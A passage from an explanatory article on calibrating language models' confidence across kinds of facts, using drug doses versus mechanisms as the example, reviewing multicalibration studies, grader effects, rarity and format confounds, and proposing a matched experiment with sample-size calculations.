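Separate corrections also become awkward when groups overlap. A claim about a child's dose of a rare drug belongs to the groups for doses, rare drugs and children's medicine, and each group might need a different correction. Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated in every group on a list, including overlapping ones. A common way to achieve it is to find the group and confidence level with the largest error, weighted by how many claims it affects, shift the scores there to match the true accuracy, and repeat until only small errors remain.

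In the earlier example, every claim has a confidence of 0.8, but only 65% of the dose claims are true, compared with 95% of the mechanism claims. The procedure would lower the confidence for dose claims to 0.65 and raise it for mechanism claims to 0.95. If each kind makes up half of the claims, each shift reduces the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.15², or 0.01125. Together they remove the whole grouping loss of 0.0225. A threshold of 0.9 would then reject all the dose claims and accept all the mechanism claims.

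Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, applied this idea to claims taken from biographies of 8,541 people. They defined 77 overlapping groups from attributes such as sex and scored each claim in several ways. One score, tested with Llama 2 7B, was the share of the model's repeated biographies of a person that contained the claim. After Platt scaling, the typical gap between that score and accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points overall but 24 points in the worst group. Adding a term for each group to the scaling formula reduced the worst gap to about 8 points. The largest of 77 gaps must be partly due to chance, but the improvement suggests that most of it was real. The groups describe people, so the test doesn't show whether claims about causes need a different correction from claims about dates.

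The most recent work also groups answers by how the model reasoned. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, took the probability of "true" that Qwen3 8B gave its own answers and corrected it by topic. Among computer security questions with a corrected confidence of 70% to 80%, the average confidence of 76% closely matched the accuracy of 75%. But the model was right only 50% of the time when it had seriously considered several answers in its reasoning, and 91% of the time when it hadn't. Only about 87 answers fell in this band, so both figures are rough, but the difference is too large to be chance.

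To correct such errors, Fedorova and colleagues had another model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or checked a step. Grouping by these answers as well as by topic reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% on four sets of questions. Splitting claims into "dose" and "mechanism" may therefore not be enough, because a dose the model expressed uncertainty about and one it stated directly could have the same corrected confidence but very different accuracy.

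### New models and new questions

Any correction or threshold depends on the model and questions used to fit it. Post-training often pushes token probabilities towards 1, so a threshold of 0.9 that worked for a base model might accept nearly every answer from its assistant version.

Fedorova and colleagues also show how badly a correction can work on other questions. They fitted one ordinary correction to Qwen3 8B's multiple-choice answers on MMLU and another to its short answers on PopQA. They then tested each on both sets. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

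| | Tested on MMLU | Tested on PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.382 |
| Correction fitted on MMLU | 0.137 | 0.464 |
| Correction fitted on PopQA | 0.439 | 0.148 |

Each correction worked well on the question set it was fitted on and made the scores worse on the other. Qwen3 8B got 83% of the MMLU questions right but only 21% of the PopQA questions, so a correction that suited one set made confidence far too high or far too low on the other. Corrections based only on the model's reasoning transferred better. The one fitted on MMLU improved the Brier score on PopQA to 0.245, but the one fitted on PopQA still made the MMLU score slightly worse (0.240).

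The two sets differ in format as well as difficulty, so this is an extreme case. The gap between dosage and mechanism questions on ChiDrug is smaller, but a hospital that set its confidence threshold using mostly mechanism questions would probably still trust too many wrong doses.

### Equally strict marking

Uneven marking can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident about doses, and numbers are hard to mark consistently. When Haas and colleagues had an automatic grader mark the same responses ten times, its verdicts on approximate numbers were among the least consistent. In one response, the figure for how many stars an astronomer could classify in an hour was 180, while the answer key had 200.

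Uneven strictness in marking also affects which confidence score looks best. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight confidence scores under seven marking methods, using four models and four sets of questions. The ranking of the scores changed with the marking method.

One cause was answer length. Sequence probability falls as an answer grows, and some marking methods that count shared words also penalise longer answers. A long correct answer then gets low confidence and is marked wrong, which makes the confidence look more accurate than it is. Under several of these methods, answer length predicted the marks about as well as real measures of confidence did, but it ranked last when language models did the marking.

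Santilli and colleagues prove that random marking errors push the AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any score, while errors that depend on the same thing as the score, such as answer length, can move it in either direction. They studied questions with a single right answer. Length is likely to be a bigger problem when comparing doses with explanations, because explanations are much longer. When they compared graders with human verdicts on 450 answers, language models agreed with people best. They still recommend checking a language-model grader against people before using it on a new task, so doses and explanations would each need their own check.

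### Rarity and format as rival explanations

Even a clear difference between doses and mechanisms would not show that the kind of fact caused it. Doses may appear less often in the training text, and people usually ask about them in a different format.

The evidence is stronger for rarity. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. When ChatGPT was wrong, it often named something better known than the right answer. The more Wikipedia articles mentioned a wrong answer together with the subject of the question, the higher the token probability ChatGPT tended to give it. After Ni and colleagues controlled for other measures of popularity, this correlation was 0.66 for songs and 0.50 for films.

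A model could make the same mistake with a rare drug by giving a dose that often appears near its name, such as the dose of a better-known drug that doctors prescribe with it. Adding information about popularity to the confidence scores reduced the average calibration error from 0.356 to 0.050. But any correction fitted to marked answers would reduce that error, so popularity may explain only part of the improvement.

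Popularity doesn't explain everything either. For basketball players' birthplaces, the same correlation was only 0.04, which Ni and colleagues attribute to how rarely players and cities appear together in Wikipedia. A correction for popularity fitted on songs would not work on birthplaces.

The effect also varies between newer models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested the facts that models state about 600 subjects in three bands of popularity. In each band, between 75% and 79% of GPT-5.4's statements were true. The model covered 39% of the known facts about the most popular subjects and 24% of those about the least popular, so it mostly stated less about obscure subjects instead of making more errors. DeepSeek V3.2's share of true statements rose from 51% for the least popular subjects to 63% for the most popular. These figures measure accuracy and not calibration, but they suggest that rarity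 may explain less of the difference in some models than in others.

Format can also produce a gap by itself, because a model that alternates between several right answers has low semantic confidence in each. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, built 12,000 questions to measure this effect. They used the same templates throughout and changed details such as a range of years, so that a question had one, two, four or six right answers. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 70B:

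| | One right answer | Six right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Score based on sequence probability | 77.6% | 71.0% |
| Stated percentage | 94.8% | 92.3% |

As the number of right answers to a question increased, accuracy rose while every measure of confidence fell. Agreement between answers overstated accuracy by 3 points when there was one right answer and understated it by 26 points when there were six, although the questions asked for the same kinds of fact. Metformin has two right starting doses and some drugs have only one, so this effect could produce differences in confidence relative to accuracy among doses as well as between doses and mechanisms.

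Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, because the number of options can affect the measured calibration error. Kissling and colleagues found much higher calibration errors on a second dataset, which offered four options per question, than on their main one, which often offered more. When they cut the main set to five options, the difference nearly disappeared. GPT-2 Large was right 49.0% of the time on the reduced set, with a calibration error of 0.33, and OPT 6.7B was right 49.3% of the time on the second dataset, with an error of 0.32. Models can therefore appear better calibrated on one kind of fact mainly because the questions about it offer a different number of options.

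### A test that could separate the explanations

A matched experiment could tell these explanations apart. The following design is a proposal, and its sample sizes are illustrations.

**Choosing the drugs.** Researchers would select 600 drugs, with 200 in each of three bands based on how often people write about them. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares the number of recorded facts that point to a subject, its frequency in Wikipedia text and its page views, and concludes that the three aren't interchangeable. Frequency in text suits this experiment best because it is the closest to what a model learns from. With an open model whose training data is public, researchers could do even better by counting the documents that contain both the drug and the particular dose or mechanism, since a famous drug can still have an obscure dose for children.

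**Asking the questions.** Each model would answer three questions about each drug:

- What is the usual starting dose for an adult with a named condition?
- Which protein or other target does the drug mainly act on?
- How does the drug work?

The answer to the question about the target is about as short as a dose, but like the remaining question, it concerns the mechanism. If models are well calibrated on targets and badly calibrated on doses, answer length can't explain the difference. Researchers would also ask for the dose and the target in multiple-choice form, with the same number of options for each.

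**Marking the claims.** The researchers would split the answers into atomic claims, treating causal links such as "by inhibiting complex I" as separate claims. The answer key would list every acceptable dose and label disputed mechanisms as disputed, so the researchers could analyse them separately. Two pharmacists would mark a sample of each kind of claim without seeing the model's confidence. The researchers would use that sample to estimate how often the automatic grader was too strict or too lenient for each kind.

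For every claim, the researchers would record the token probability when the model first wrote it, the share of ten repeated answers that agree with it, and the percentage confidence the model states when asked about that claim alone. Testing both a base model and its assistant version would show how much post-training affects the results.

**Comparing accuracy at equal confidence.** A logistic regression could then predict whether a claim is true:

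ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × confidence + *d* × kind + *r* × rarity + *m* × format

*P* is the chance that the claim is true, and the letters before the multiplication signs are weights the regression estimates. The equation has the same form as Liu and Wu's correction with a term for each group. If *d* is close to zero, knowing the kind of fact adds little to the prediction once confidence, rarity and format are known. Researchers should also let *b* differ between the kinds, because accuracy could rise faster with confidence for one than for the other.

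| Result at equal confidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Doses are less accurate in every band of rarity and in both formats | The kind of fact |
| The gap disappears when the facts are equally common in text | Rarity |
| Doses and targets match, but claims in explanations differ | Length or format |
| The gap changes when pharmacists replace the automatic grader | Marking |

### How many claims it would take

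The margin of error for a share *p* measured on *n* independent claims is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

at the usual 95% level. If 80% of the claims in a confidence bin are true, 100 claims give a margin of about 8 percentage points and 500 give 3.5. The difference between two kinds is less certain than either share. With 100 claims of each kind, its margin is about 11 points, and with 500 of each it is 5.

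Six hundred drugs would supply 600 starting doses, or 120 in each of five confidence bins if they were spread evenly, with a margin of error of about 7 points per bin. Dividing each bin by rarity would leave groups of 40 with a margin of about 12 points, so the analysis needs a regression that uses all the bins together. If most scores were above 90%, as assistants' scores often are, the lower bins would have far fewer doses. The experiment could detect a gap as large as the one between 65% and 95%, but would probably miss a 5-point gap.

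Explanations would supply many more claims, but those from one answer aren't independent. If each explanation contributes *k* claims to a bin and the correlation between their verdicts is ρ, the number of claims has to be divided by

1 + (*k* − 1)ρ

With five claims per explanation and a correlation of 0.3 among them, 500 claims give only as much information as about 227 independent ones (500 divided by 2.2), and the margin of error grows from 3.5 to 5.2 points. Doses can be related too, since drugs of the same class often have similar doses and a model may get several wrong for the same reason. Researchers could allow for both problems by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole drug classes, with all the claims about each class kept together, and measuring how much the estimated gap varies between samples.
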